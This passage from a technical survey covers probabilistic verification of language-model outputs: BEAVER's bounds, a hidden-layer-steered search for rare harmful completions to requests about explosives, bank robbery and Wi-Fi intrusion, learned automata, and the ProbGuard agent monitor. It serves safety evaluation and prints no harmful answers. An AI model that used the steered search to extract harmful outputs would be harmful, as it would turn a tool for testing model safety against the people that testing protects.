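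A real vocabulary can have about 150,000 tokens, which is too many leaves to add at every step. BEAVER therefore keeps at most 500 next tokens, chosen from the most probable ones that together make up 99% of the probability. It also limits the frontier to 10,000 leaves and drops the least probable when there are more. The probability of everything it drops goes into a running total M:

upper bound = lower bound + unresolved leaves + M

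As with a sink, counting all the dropped probability towards the property keeps the upper bound valid. Further steps can't recover the dropped probability, so the interval can never be narrower than M.

In tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, M averaged 0.0015 for leaked email addresses, 0.018 for toxicity and 0.024 for insecure code. When they limited the frontier to 1,000 leaves on the model Qwen3-4B, M rose from 0.018 to 0.054 on the code task, but only 5 of the 300 verdicts changed, and two runs with identical settings can differ by that many.

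### What the optimality theorem covers

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER reaches any tolerance ε in no more forward passes than any other program that starts from the prompt alone and expands one prefix per pass.

The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never raises a text's probability, so if a prefix has a probability above ε, every shorter prefix of it does too. A program that hasn't expanded such a prefix still has an unresolved leaf above ε, either that prefix or a shorter one leading to it. Every program must therefore expand all unfinished prefixes above ε. BEAVER expands only these, because it always takes the most probable leaf and stops once that leaf is no longer above ε. In the toy planner, these prefixes are the start, P, PF, F and FP, hence the five passes.

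The order of expansion therefore doesn't matter in a run that reaches its tolerance. The extraction of Spieker and colleagues would expand the same prefixes, level by level, if it had no token threshold and used ε as its path floor. Expanding the most probable leaf first helps when the budget runs out before the run reaches its tolerance, because after any number of passes, the most probable prefix that BEAVER has left unexpanded is no more probable than the one any other method would have left.

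The theorem doesn't guarantee that BEAVER gives the narrowest interval for a particular property. Suppose two prefixes are open, A with probability 0.10 and B with 0.08. A has 1,000 equally likely next tokens, while B is followed by the end token with probability 0.99. BEAVER expands A first, which doesn't narrow the interval. Expanding B would produce a complete response, and labelling it would narrow the interval by 0.079. The program can't determine this in advance, but a rule that used information about the property or likely endings might choose B first.

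Wadhwa and colleagues tried an alternative rule that multiplies each leaf's probability by an optimistic estimate of how often violations occur nearby. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 73 prompts as safe with this rule, compared with 54 with its usual rule, but used 30% more passes. The usual rule reached its own final counts in the fewest passes on every model and task in the comparison.

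The interval can also be wide after the search reaches its tolerance, because thousands of leaves below ε can add up to a large probability. Wadhwa and colleagues measured the average width and number of passes at three tolerances for Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance | Code: passes | Code: width | Toxicity: passes | Toxicity: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
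| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance takes five to seven times as many passes, and on the toxicity task it narrows the interval by only about 0.045. If that pattern continued, closing the remaining gap would take four more reductions and roughly 10 million passes per prompt. Many decisions need less precision, because the whole interval only has to lie on one side of the threshold. On the code task, tightening the tolerance from the loosest setting to the tightest settled 77 of the 176 undecided prompts, mostly as safe.

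Strictly, the theorem applies only to the algorithm without pruning. At the first step, the 99% rule could drop a single token with a probability of almost 0.01, nearly ten times the tolerance Wadhwa and colleagues used for code and toxicity. M includes that token's probability, so the interval remains valid.

### Steering the search with hidden layers

At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER never expands a prefix with a probability of one in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes how to search for texts this rare using information from inside the network.

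A language model processes a prefix in a series of layers, each of which produces a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents the prefix. Earlier research found that some features of a text correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. To find a direction for harm, the method collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses that an unrestricted model generated for the prompt. It averages the vectors of each group and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from harmless responses towards harmful ones.

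Each prefix y then receives a score:

f(y) = p(y) · ( b / |y| + Σₗ cos(v, rₗ(y)) )

Here p(y) is the probability of the prefix, |y| is its length in tokens, and rₗ(y) is its vector after layer l. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The positive constant b gives short prefixes a bonus, so the search can still explore a response that starts out looking harmless.

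The program uses half its budget to repeatedly expand the highest-scoring leaf with the K most probable next tokens. Whenever a new prefix is harmful, the program adds its probability to the lower bound and stops expanding that branch. It uses the other half to take a promising leaf and keep appending the most probable next token until the text becomes harmful or reaches the length limit.

The lower bound is sound even if v is a poor guide, because the score only determines the search order, and the program adds each harmful text's probability to the bound. The paper assumes that harm is prefix-closed, so a harmful prefix contributes its whole probability.

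The sum is valid only if each text counts once, so the program has to remove a leaf after counting it. The published pseudocode doesn't show this step. If the program rescales the K probabilities to sum to 1, the bound holds for a decoder that samples from the top K tokens, but it could be too high for the full distribution.

The paper reports four experiments, with requests such as how to make an explosive or rob a bank. Each covers five temperatures and two values of K, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful response in any of the 40 settings, while the search found a positive lower bound in 38:

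| Request | Model | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive, "peaceful purposes" | Phi-4 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A positive lower bound is weak evidence of danger by itself, since almost any text has some probability. The size of the bound is more informative, but the uncertainty is large. In the setting with the highest lower bound for the bomb request, sampling gives an upper limit of 0.049 at 95% confidence, about 80,000 times the lower bound. In the first three experiments, the oracle also flags any response that contains one of three listed names, regardless of what the response says about them.

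The texts found by the search may be more useful than the bounds. In one case, the search found a rare token that was consistently among the ten most probable and led the model to give harmful answers. Developers could use such examples for further training.

Wadhwa and colleagues implemented the method themselves and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. The steered search certified fewer prompts as risky for both models they tried. On the code task it certified 12 and 13, against 19 and 18 for BEAVER, and on toxicity it certified 6 and 20, against 8 and 47. It also used 1.1 to 1.8 times as many forward passes, because it has to run the network on each new prefix to get that prefix's hidden vectors.

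This comparison suits BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if violations have a total probability above 10%, and violations that common often lie on probable paths. The comparison doesn't test the steered search on the rare harms it was designed for.

### Where the time goes

The published running times come from different models and hardware, so they don't rank the methods, but they do show what limits each one:

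| Run | Output limit | States or tree nodes | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMChecker, Mistral-7B | 5 tokens | 260,351 | 23,023 s to extract, 25,751 s to build and check |
| Spieker and colleagues, molecules | 20 tokens | 13,150 (mean) | 485 s to extract, 43 s to check |
| BEAVER, insecure code | 32 tokens | 5,141 (mean) | 133 s |
| BEAVER, toxicity | 32 tokens | 3,418 (mean) | 123 s |

The largest chain that Gross and colleagues report took more than 13 hours to extract, for five tokens of text. Judging by its numbers of states and transitions, this required about 20,000 forward passes, at more than a second per pass. BEAVER's code runs averaged about 240 passes per second across all the prompts in progress. Across LLMChecker's gender queries, extraction time follows the number of texts more closely than the number of passes, so much of that time probably went into work that the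 program repeats for every text, such as calculating the gender score.

The second half of LLMChecker's running time also looks avoidable. Between the gender queries for Genstruct-7B and Mistral-7B, the number of states grew ninefold, from 28,528 to 255,085, while the time to build and check the chain grew 97-fold. The calculation on a finished tree takes time proportional to its size, so the extra time probably comes from building the chain from the PRISM file, where testing every command against every state would make the work grow with the square of the chain's size. Supplying the transitions directly would avoid this. A graphics processor would speed up the calculation but help little if most of the time goes into reading the file.

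For the molecule generator, extraction takes 92% of the time, so even an instantaneous model checker would save only 8%. Spieker and colleagues ran these experiments on a laptop and reported no running times for refinement. Each round of refinement runs PRISM again. For a property of finished texts, the program could instead add the new successful leaves to the previous total.

Maintaining BEAVER's tree takes less than 1% of its running time. On the code task, forward passes take 90%. On the toxicity task, the classifier takes 73%, so a faster classifier would help much more than a faster language model. The two minutes are the time for one prompt when 32 run at once on the same server, which finishes a prompt every four to five seconds overall.

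Batching explains much of this difference, since a graphics processor can handle many prefixes much faster together than separately. Kapoor and colleagues expand the tree level by level, so a tree eight tokens deep needs only eight rounds if each level fits in memory. LLMChecker expands the tree branch by branch, so it has no such batches.

BEAVER needs the result of each pass to choose the next prefix, so Wadhwa and colleagues keep the processor busy by running several prompts at once. This shortens the total running time but not the time for a single prompt. A version of BEAVER that must reach its tolerance could expand all its open prefixes above ε in one batch. By the argument behind the optimality theorem, none of those passes would be wasted.

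### Long and varied outputs

Better software can't remove the exponential growth in the number of texts. Suppose a model generates 32 tokens, each from ten equally likely options. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER expands 111 prefixes and stops at the third token, with 1,000 open leaves of probability 0.001 each. No method could meet this tolerance in fewer passes, but if no violation has appeared, the interval is still [0, 1]. To reach any complete text, BEAVER would need a tolerance below 10⁻³¹.

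Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty in bits per token, where one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely tokens. If the average is H bits, a typical text of n tokens has a probability of about 2^(−nH), and there are about 2^(nH) such texts. At one bit per token, there are about a million typical texts of 20 tokens and about 10⁶⁰ of 200 tokens.

All three methods fail when the probability is this widely spread. Refinement recovers only a few low-probability branches per round, and BEAVER reaches its tolerance long before the texts end. The steered search can still find harmful texts, but each adds only about 10⁻⁶⁰ to the lower bound, even if half of all outputs are harmful.

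The effect already appears in short outputs. For Qwen3-4B, the average interval for leaked email addresses was 0.004 wide after 16 passes, with responses of at most 16 tokens. On the code task, with at most 32 tokens, it was about 0.25 wide after more than 1,100 passes. Refusals are also hard to certify, because a model can word them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 301 cases in which a reasoning model had decided to refuse a request for toxic text before it wrote its answer. They could certify only one answer as safe, because most possible wordings had probabilities below the tolerance.

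Prefix-closed violations that appear early are easier to prove, however long the output. Less random decoding also narrows the interval. At temperature 0.5, the average interval for Qwen3-4B on the code task was 0.042 wide after 531 passes, but that result applies only to a system that runs at this temperature. At higher temperatures, two refusals that differ in one early word remain separate branches to the end, even if the difference doesn't affect the property. Avoiding that duplication would require a chain that merges such prefixes.

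## Can a smaller chain be learned instead of unrolled?

A chain that merged prefixes with the same future could cover long texts with few states. Researchers have tried to build such chains by querying a network, grouping its internal vectors, and watching what an agent does. These chains can describe behaviour of any length, but most of them group states whose futures are only roughly the same, so the certified interval no longer applies.

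### When merging is exact

Merging is exact if the grouping is lumpable. This means that all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each other block. For any two states s and t in one block, and any other block C,

Σ P(s, u) = Σ P(t, u), with both sums over all states u in C

The blocks then form a smaller Markov chain. If all states in each block also have the same label, the smaller chain gives the same reachability probabilities as the original.

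In the toy planner's τ chain, the query `P=?[F "ordered"]` needs only five blocks instead of 11 states: the start, P, PF, one block for the two ordered plans, and a "failed" block for everything else, including the sinks.

| From | To P | To PF | To an ordered plan | To the failed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| P | 0 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| PF | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

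The result is 0.90 × (0.27 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.8415, as before. The failed block contains F and FP, although the planner ends the plan with probability 0.36 after F and 0.90 after FP. This difference doesn't affect the result because every move from either prefix stays in the block. It would affect a query about the length of the plan, so whether a merge is exact depends on the property. This merge also gives only the lower end of the certified interval, because it no longer separates the sinks from the misordered plans.

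The blocks are hard to find. To show that two prefixes have the same future, a program usually has to explore what follows both of them, and merging was meant to avoid that work. Violations of prefix-closed rules are an exception, because once a prefix breaks such a rule, every continuation also breaks it and belongs in the failed block.

### Merging by the last token

A cheaper approach is to merge prefixes that look alike. P and FP both end in P, but E follows them with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.90, so they are not lumpable. A program that merged them anyway would have to average the two. Weighted by how often the planner reaches each prefix, the average is

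(0.90 × 0.27 + 0.048 × 0.90) / (0.90 + 0.048) ≈ 0.302

| Plan | Exact probability | With P and FP merged |
|---|---|---|
| PE (ordered) | 0.2430 | 0.2717 |
| FPE (misordered) | 0.0432 | 0.0145 |
| Total | 0.2862 | 0.2862 |

The total is correct, but the merged chain gives the misordered plan only a third of its true probability. Merging can also overestimate that probability. Merging F and PF, which both end in F, gives E a probability of about 0.884 after either prefix, which raises the probability of the misordered plan FE from 0.0288 to 0.0707.

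The Markov property holds by construction when the states are whole prefixes. In the merged chain it is only an approximation, and the computed probabilities are no longer lower bounds, as the figure for PE shows. A weaker guarantee is possible. If the merged chain's probability for any set of next tokens is off by at most ε, its error after L steps is at most L × ε. For FP the error on E alone is about 0.6, so after two steps the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

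A longer memory would separate P from FP, but the number of states grows exponentially with its length. Usatenko and colleagues study chains in which each earlier symbol adds its own term to the next symbol's probability, so the number of parameters grows only linearly. Their analysis covers binary sequences rather than real text.

### Learning an automaton by queries

In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, an older kind of network that reads text one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. According to Spieker and colleagues, the extraction used queries in the style of L*, a classic learning algorithm. L* queries whether particular strings belong to a language, proposes an automaton, and requests a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. The resulting automaton accepts or rejects strings but has no probabilities.

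In a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), each state has a distribution over the next symbol, and the current state and the chosen symbol together determine the next state. A PDFA is therefore a Markov chain with symbols on its transitions. It can contain loops, so a few states can describe texts of any length.

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, start from an exact condition for giving two prefixes u and v the same state:

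P(uw) / P(u) = P(vw) / P(v) for every continuation w

Here P(u) is the probability that a text begins with u. Each continuation must have the same probability after both prefixes. This condition is stricter than lumpability because it preserves individual symbols as well as blocks. P and FP fail when w is E.

Two prefixes of a real language model will rarely match exactly, so the experiments on numbers described below use a looser test. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 steps and treats two distributions as equal if every symbol's probability falls in the same step for both. The learning algorithm, called Omit-Zero, then works roughly as follows:

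1. It represents each known state by one prefix that leads there.
2. It extends that prefix by each symbol the model allows and requests the model's distributions after the result and after some test continuations.
3. If these match a known state, it adds a transition to that state. Otherwise it creates a new one.
4. It compares the finished automaton with the model, and any string on which they differ leads to a further state.

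If the target is a PDFA, the algorithm finds the smallest equivalent one. A follow-up, *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024), describes a learner that succeeds whenever the model has finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes. A model that always closed as many brackets as it had opened would have infinitely many classes, because it would need a separate state for each number of open brackets.

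The guarantee doesn't hold for the GPT-2 experiments because no program can compare an automaton with GPT-2 on every string. Omit-Zero instead compares them on strings drawn at random from the automaton, so it can miss a wrong merge that affects only rare strings.

Carrasco and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to writing numbers between 0 and 1. In one experiment it could use only the ten digits, and in the other it could use all 994 of its numeric tokens. They drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the learned automaton and tested whether the distributions differed:

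| Comparison | Digits only | 994 numeric tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers sorted into 10 bins | p = 0.64 | p = 0.76 |
| Numbers sorted into 20 bins | p = 0.49 | p close to 0 |
| Numbers compared without bins | p = 0.86 | p close to 0 |
| Length of the written number | p = 0.99 | p close to 0 |

A p-value close to 0 means that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The automaton for the larger vocabulary therefore reproduces the first decimal digit but not the finer detail. The 100-step grid may partly explain this. If 994 tokens share the probability, most must have less than 0.01 each, so those tokens fall in the lowest step and the learner can't distinguish them.

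The high p-values for digits show only that 10,000 samples revealed no difference. An output with a probability of one in a million would probably appear in neither sample. If every merge is correct, the grid gives only a loose guarantee. With ten digits and an end symbol, the automaton's probability for a set of next symbols can be off by up to 0.05, and this error can accumulate with every digit.

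The symbols in these automata don't have to be tokens. In another experiment, Carrasco and colleagues used whole words to compare how GPT-2 completes "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", with ten subjects to choose from and only the two most probable retained. The result depended on a tokeniser setting that controls whether a word starts with a space:

| Subject of the sentence | With the space | Without the space |
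|---|---|---|
| The man | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Without the space, "medicine" becomes three tokens. Each setting follows only one way of splitting a word, so neither column gives the total probability of the word as text.

Once the automaton exists, further analysis needs no forward passes. Learning the automaton for 994 tokens, with a time limit of 300 seconds, and drawing the 10,000 numbers took 308 seconds in total. Carrasco and colleagues suggest studying the automaton's properties directly instead of relying on samples, which a model checker could do. The checker's answer would be exact for the automaton, but nobody would know how far it was from GPT-2's true probability.

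### Clustering hidden states

Other methods group the vectors inside the network. A recurrent network carries its memory from one step to the next in such a vector, so that vector is a natural choice of state. But it is continuous and has many dimensions, and a model checker for a finite chain needs a finite number of states.

*DeepCruiser* (2018) uses principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to the k directions along which they vary most, then divides the reduced space into cells. *DeepSeer* (2023) notes two weaknesses of the interval-based grid in a related method, DeepStellar. With m intervals in each of k directions, the grid has m^k cells, so their number grows exponentially with k, and a new vector can still fall outside all of them. *DeepSeer* instead uses a statistical clustering method that assigns every vector to one of a fixed number of groups.

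*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied both approaches to large language models. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model produces 131,072 numbers across its layers for each token. LUNA reduces these to fewer numbers, assigns each result to a cell or cluster, and counts the moves between them as the model processes a set of texts. The probability of a transition is its share of all moves out of the starting cell or cluster.

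Unlike the softmax probabilities in a prefix tree, this probability measures how often the model moved between two clusters over many prompts. A PCTL query would therefore give an average over those prompts, not the probability of harm for one prompt. A transformer also reads its stored vectors for all earlier tokens at every step, so clusters of the latest vector alone leave out information that the network uses.

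Song and colleagues mainly use the chain to detect bad outputs. To detect hallucinations, they score each cluster by the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it, and a new answer by the average score of the clusters it visits. They measure success by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the detector ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

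On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best chain for a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model reached 0.90, but the average was 0.69. Even that average is inflated, because Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings and included only those whose chains showed a statistically significant difference between normal and abnormal outputs. These made up 64% of the combinations for HumanEval and only 20% for the Alpaca model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

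These chains can represent an answer of any length, because a long answer revisits the same few hundred clusters. But they don't preserve the probability of any particular text, and LUNA gives no bound on how far a result computed on the chain can differ from the model's behaviour.

### Choosing actions in a known environment

If a language model controls a system, the states can describe that system instead of the text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), who also created LLMChecker, take this approach in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*.

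The user supplies the environment as an MDP in the PRISM language. For each state, the tool writes a prompt that describes the situation, such as the taxi's position and remaining fuel, and asks for the next action. It extracts an action from the answer and adds only the states that this action can lead to. Once no new states appear, Storm checks the resulting Markov chain.

Merging is exact here because the prompt contains only the current state, so the model receives the same input however the taxi got there. If the prompt also included the history of moves, the model's output could depend on the route to a state, and the merge would fail in the same way as the merge of P and FP.

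In one environment, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes. It moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The table shows the probability of ever falling into the water:

| Who chooses the moves | Reachable states | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 0.97 |
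| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 0 |
| A network trained on the task by reinforcement learning | 14 | 0.18 |

Mistral's zero means that its agent never falls into the water, but the agent never reaches the goal either. It can avoid all risk of the water only by staying in the four cells of the top row, which requires the model to answer "up" in every cell. The agent then slides along the edge forever. A second query, for the probability of reaching the goal, would show this failure by returning 0.

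The chain has at most 17 states, and these results cover any number of moves, whereas a prefix tree of the same conversation would keep growing. But the chain contains no token probabilities. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed so that each prompt always gets the same answer, so all the randomness comes from the ice. If the model would output "left" 60% of the time and "down" 40% of the time, the chain includes only the answer produced with that seed. The results are exact for one seed, one wording of the prompt and one method of extracting the action.

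They attribute this limitation to Ollama, the program they used to run the models, which didn't provide next-token probabilities at the time. With those probabilities, the tool could build a small prefix tree for each prompt and add up the probability of each action. Models that follow the instructions answer in one word, so these trees would take little compute to build. The result would cover both the model's randomness and an unlimited number of moves.

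### Learning from an agent's traces

Many agents work in environments that nobody has modeled as an MDP. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns the chain from recordings of the agent. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the recordings.

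While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. In tests with a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour from 40.6% to 14.1% and task completion from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%.

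These results show that the warnings are useful, but they don't establish that the probabilities are accurate. The warning also restates the safety rule, and that alone might help. In a separate test on a driving system with no language model, a threshold of 0.7 raised an alarm in every scenario where nothing went wrong.

The household chains are estimated from only 30 recordings per task. To avoid treating unseen transitions as impossible, the program adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible. Suppose the agent leaves a state 30 times and never enters the unsafe state, which is one of four possible next states. The chain still gives the unsafe state a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. Over ten steps through such states, the predicted risk reaches 26%, even though the recordings contain no unsafe event.

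More recordings would reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. They used a small number of recordings to see whether the monitor would be useful with realistic amounts of data.

Even that guarantee assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a poor choice of facts. An agent that left the kitchen to fetch a package from the porch and one that left to clean the garage may have very different chances of returning in time. If the facts don't distinguish them, the chain gives both the same average chance, and adding more recordings won't separate them.

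## What have the experiments found?

Researchers have extracted prefix trees from models that write manufacturing plans, molecules, short pieces of prose and answers to harmful requests. Because each computed probability is a lower bound, a low value can mean that the model rarely produces such text, or that much of the probability went to the sinks. Researchers don't always distinguish between these explanations in their published conclusions.

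### Manufacturing plans

The planner that Spieker and colleagues tested is a small GPT-2 model with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Six features describe a part: its geometry, holes, threads, surface finish, tolerance and batch size. They combine into 7,840 possible parts, and for each one the planner writes a sequence of operations such as milling, drilling and grinding. Its developers released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the parts. Spieker and colleagues extracted a chain for every part in each version's test set, 37,554 chains in all.

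The ordering rule divides the planner's 20 operations into seven that shape a part, nine that remove material and four that finish the surface. A correctly ordered plan has one shaping operation, then any number of material-removal operations, then any number of finishing operations. In the table, accuracy is the share of test parts for which the greedy plan exactly matches the reference plan. Coverage is the share for which the computed probability of a correctly ordered plan is at least 0.9.

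| Training data | Accuracy | Mean P(SUCCESS) | Mean unresolved mass | Ordering coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.576 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 0.079 | 0.705 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 0.971 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 | 1.000 |

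The chains can show improvement after accuracy reaches 100%, which happens at 15% of the data. From 10% onwards, the reference plan has more than 99.5% of the probability in SUCCESS. A factory that sampled plans at T = 1 would therefore get something other than the reference plan in roughly one run in ten with the 15% planner, and in about 3% of runs with the 70% planner. These figures don't depend on what the unexplored branches contain, because the chain gives the reference plan its exact probability.

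The ordering results are much less informative. From 10% of the data onwards, no explored plan is misordered, but nearly every chain contains only the greedy plan, because only the most probable token passed the threshold at each step. At 10%, only 1.8% of the chains branch into other plans, and at 70% none do. Test accuracy had already shown that the greedy plan nearly always matches the reference.

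The low ordering coverage at 10% therefore comes from unresolved probability mass, not from known violations. An oracle that accepted every finished plan would give the same figure. The rise to 0.971 at 30% shows that the planner concentrates its probability more with more data, but not that it learns to order operations.

The same caveat applies to several other conclusions in the paper. The reported probability of INVALID is 0 for every version except the one trained on 1% of the data, and Spieker and colleagues call this a verified property of the model. The true probability can't be exactly 0, because the softmax gives the padding token a nonzero probability at every step. For the planner trained on 5% of the data, the average could be as high as 0.371 given the unresolved probability mass.

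They also count critical prefixes, where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. With 1% of the data, 97.9% of the parts have at least one, and with 5%, only 5.5% do. From 15% onwards there are none, so they conclude that the 70% planner never approaches a decision boundary. The chains support only the weaker claim that it rarely does, because on average up to 2.6% of runs leave the explored path, and those runs could still meet a critical prefix.

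When Spieker and colleagues lowered the token threshold on the 70% planner, 1.9% of the probability stayed unresolved. They attribute this remainder to valid alternative plans. Some evidence supports this, since the probability that the lower threshold did recover went to SUCCESS. But the remainder has no labels, and it can't all be valid, because 29 of the 53 tokens describe parts rather than operations, and each of those 29 has a positive probability at every step of a plan.

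#### Temperature

Spieker and colleagues repeated the analysis for four of the planners at five temperatures between 0.5 and 2. For the 30% and 70% planners, coverage was at least 0.97 at temperatures 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and fell sharply at 1.3. They call temperatures up to 1 the certified safe range. Because coverage is a lower bound, the results support this at the three tested temperatures in that range. Pruning alone can cause the drop at 1.3, so the drop is not evidence of misordered plans.

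Suppose a planner gives the right token a probability of 0.998 at every step and divides the other 0.002 equally among the remaining 52 tokens. After 13 steps, the right plan has a probability of 0.974. At T = 1.3, with the same scores, the right token's probability falls to 0.9795 per step and the plan's to 0.76, so the part no longer counts towards coverage at 0.9. Each of the other tokens has a probability of about 0.0004, still far below the threshold of 0.005, so the program sends them all to LOW_PROB without checking what follows. Much of that probability may lead to bad plans, but the chain doesn't record how much. A lower threshold at high temperatures would help measure this.

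#### Known violations

The planner trained on 1% of the data produces misordered plans, but they make up only 0.3% of the probability that its chains retain. For the worst part, the most probable misordered plan begins with grinding and has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻³, or about one run in 286.

Spieker and colleagues write in their introduction that the most probable hidden plan of such planners violates the ordering rule, but their algorithm searched only among misordered plans, so it doesn't establish this. Nearly all the retained probability belongs to ordered plans, so the most probable plan that greedy decoding misses is probably ordered.

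### Drawing several plans and keeping a good one

A developer who can check plans automatically can sample N of them and keep one that passes. If a single plan for part x passes with probability Pₓ(φ), all N independent plans fail with probability (1 − Pₓ(φ))ᴺ. The expected success rate of this method, called best-of-N, is therefore

pass@N = average over all parts x of 1 − (1 − Pₓ(φ))ᴺ

The probability that at least one of ten draws passes is 0.40 if a plan passes with probability 0.05, and 0.97 if it passes with probability 0.3. The chain already gives the pass probability, Pₓ(φ), so the developer can compare different numbers of draws, N, without running the network again.

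Spieker and colleagues calculated this for the 1% planner with N = 10. For comparison, greedy decoding gives the reference plan for 47% of the parts at every temperature.

| Temperature | At least one ordered plan | At least one reference plan | Distinct valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.87 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
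| 2.0 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Every value is a lower bound, because raising Pₓ(φ) can only raise pass@N. The bound is tight for the reference plan, which is a single sequence. The chain either contains that sequence with its exact probability or lacks it because the program pruned it. If it was pruned, its probability is below 0.005, and ten draws would include it less than 5% of the time. The true value at T = 1 is therefore at most about 0.25, so even allowing for pruning, ten samples at that temperature find the reference plan less often than greedy decoding does.

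The bound for ordered plans can be very loose, because there are many such plans and the sinks may hold most of them. At T = 1, the 1% planner's unresolved mass averages 0.863, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.52 to nearly 1. The figures for higher temperatures are uncertain for the same reason. At T = 0.5, the lower bound rounds to 1.00, so ten draws almost always include an ordered plan.

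On that basis, Spieker and colleagues recommend best-of-N below T = 1 for planners with little training data. Despite the 1.00, it is unclear how much best-of-N improves on greedy decoding, because they don't report how often the greedy plan is ordered. It probably almost always is ordered, since the chains give so little probability to misordered plans. Even a single sample at T = 0.5 is ordered with probability at least 0.9 for 79% of the parts.

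With best-of-N, the candidates include more than one valid plan, and the chance that the reference plan is among them rises from 0.47 to 0.56. But the ordering rule can't distinguish the reference plan from other ordered plans, so only a checker that already had the reference plan could pick it out. Spieker and colleagues therefore treat 0.56 as the limit for an ideal selector.

### Molecules

The molecule generator in the same paper has 87 million parameters and learned to write SMILES strings from ZINC, a large database of molecules. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 prompts, each a single atom or a two-atom fragment such as `C`, `N` or `CC`. They kept the pruning settings from the manufacturing study and used RDKit to label the finished strings. Their totals imply this breakdown:

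| Finished strings in the chain | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Both valid and invalid | 87 |
| Only invalid | 94 |
| Only valid | 3 |
| None | 16 |

For the 90 prompts with at least one valid molecule, the average P(SUCCESS) is 0.248 and the average probability of a valid molecule is 0.084. About 66% of the probability of reaching a finished string therefore goes to strings that RDKit rejects. The grammar accepts many strings that describe no possible molecule, whereas well-formed outputs in the manufacturing study were nearly always correctly ordered too. Without the RDKit label, the model would look about three times as reliable.

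However, the 66% applies only to finished strings, which received about a quarter of the probability. Truncation accounts for very little of the rest, so nearly all of it went to LOW_PROB or INVALID.

Between 16.4% and 91.6% of all outputs would fail the RDKit test, depending on how many of the unresolved outputs are valid molecules. The finished strings aren't a fair sample for estimating where in this range the model lies. To appear in the chain, a string needs a probability of about 10⁻⁴ or more, and at most 10,000 strings can have that. A model trained on a large and varied database should spread its probability over far more molecules. The chain therefore over-represents short strings that the model ended early, and these may contain more errors than its usual output.

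Results from ordinary sampling also give a good reason not to treat 66% as a typical error rate for molecule generators. *SMolLM* (2026) trains small GPT models on 249,455 molecules from ZINC and lists 98.5% for one of them, apparently the share of its samples that RDKit can read. The comparison is loose because the models differ and because *SMolLM* samples at a temperature of 0.8 from the 40 most probable tokens, which removes many unlikely errors.

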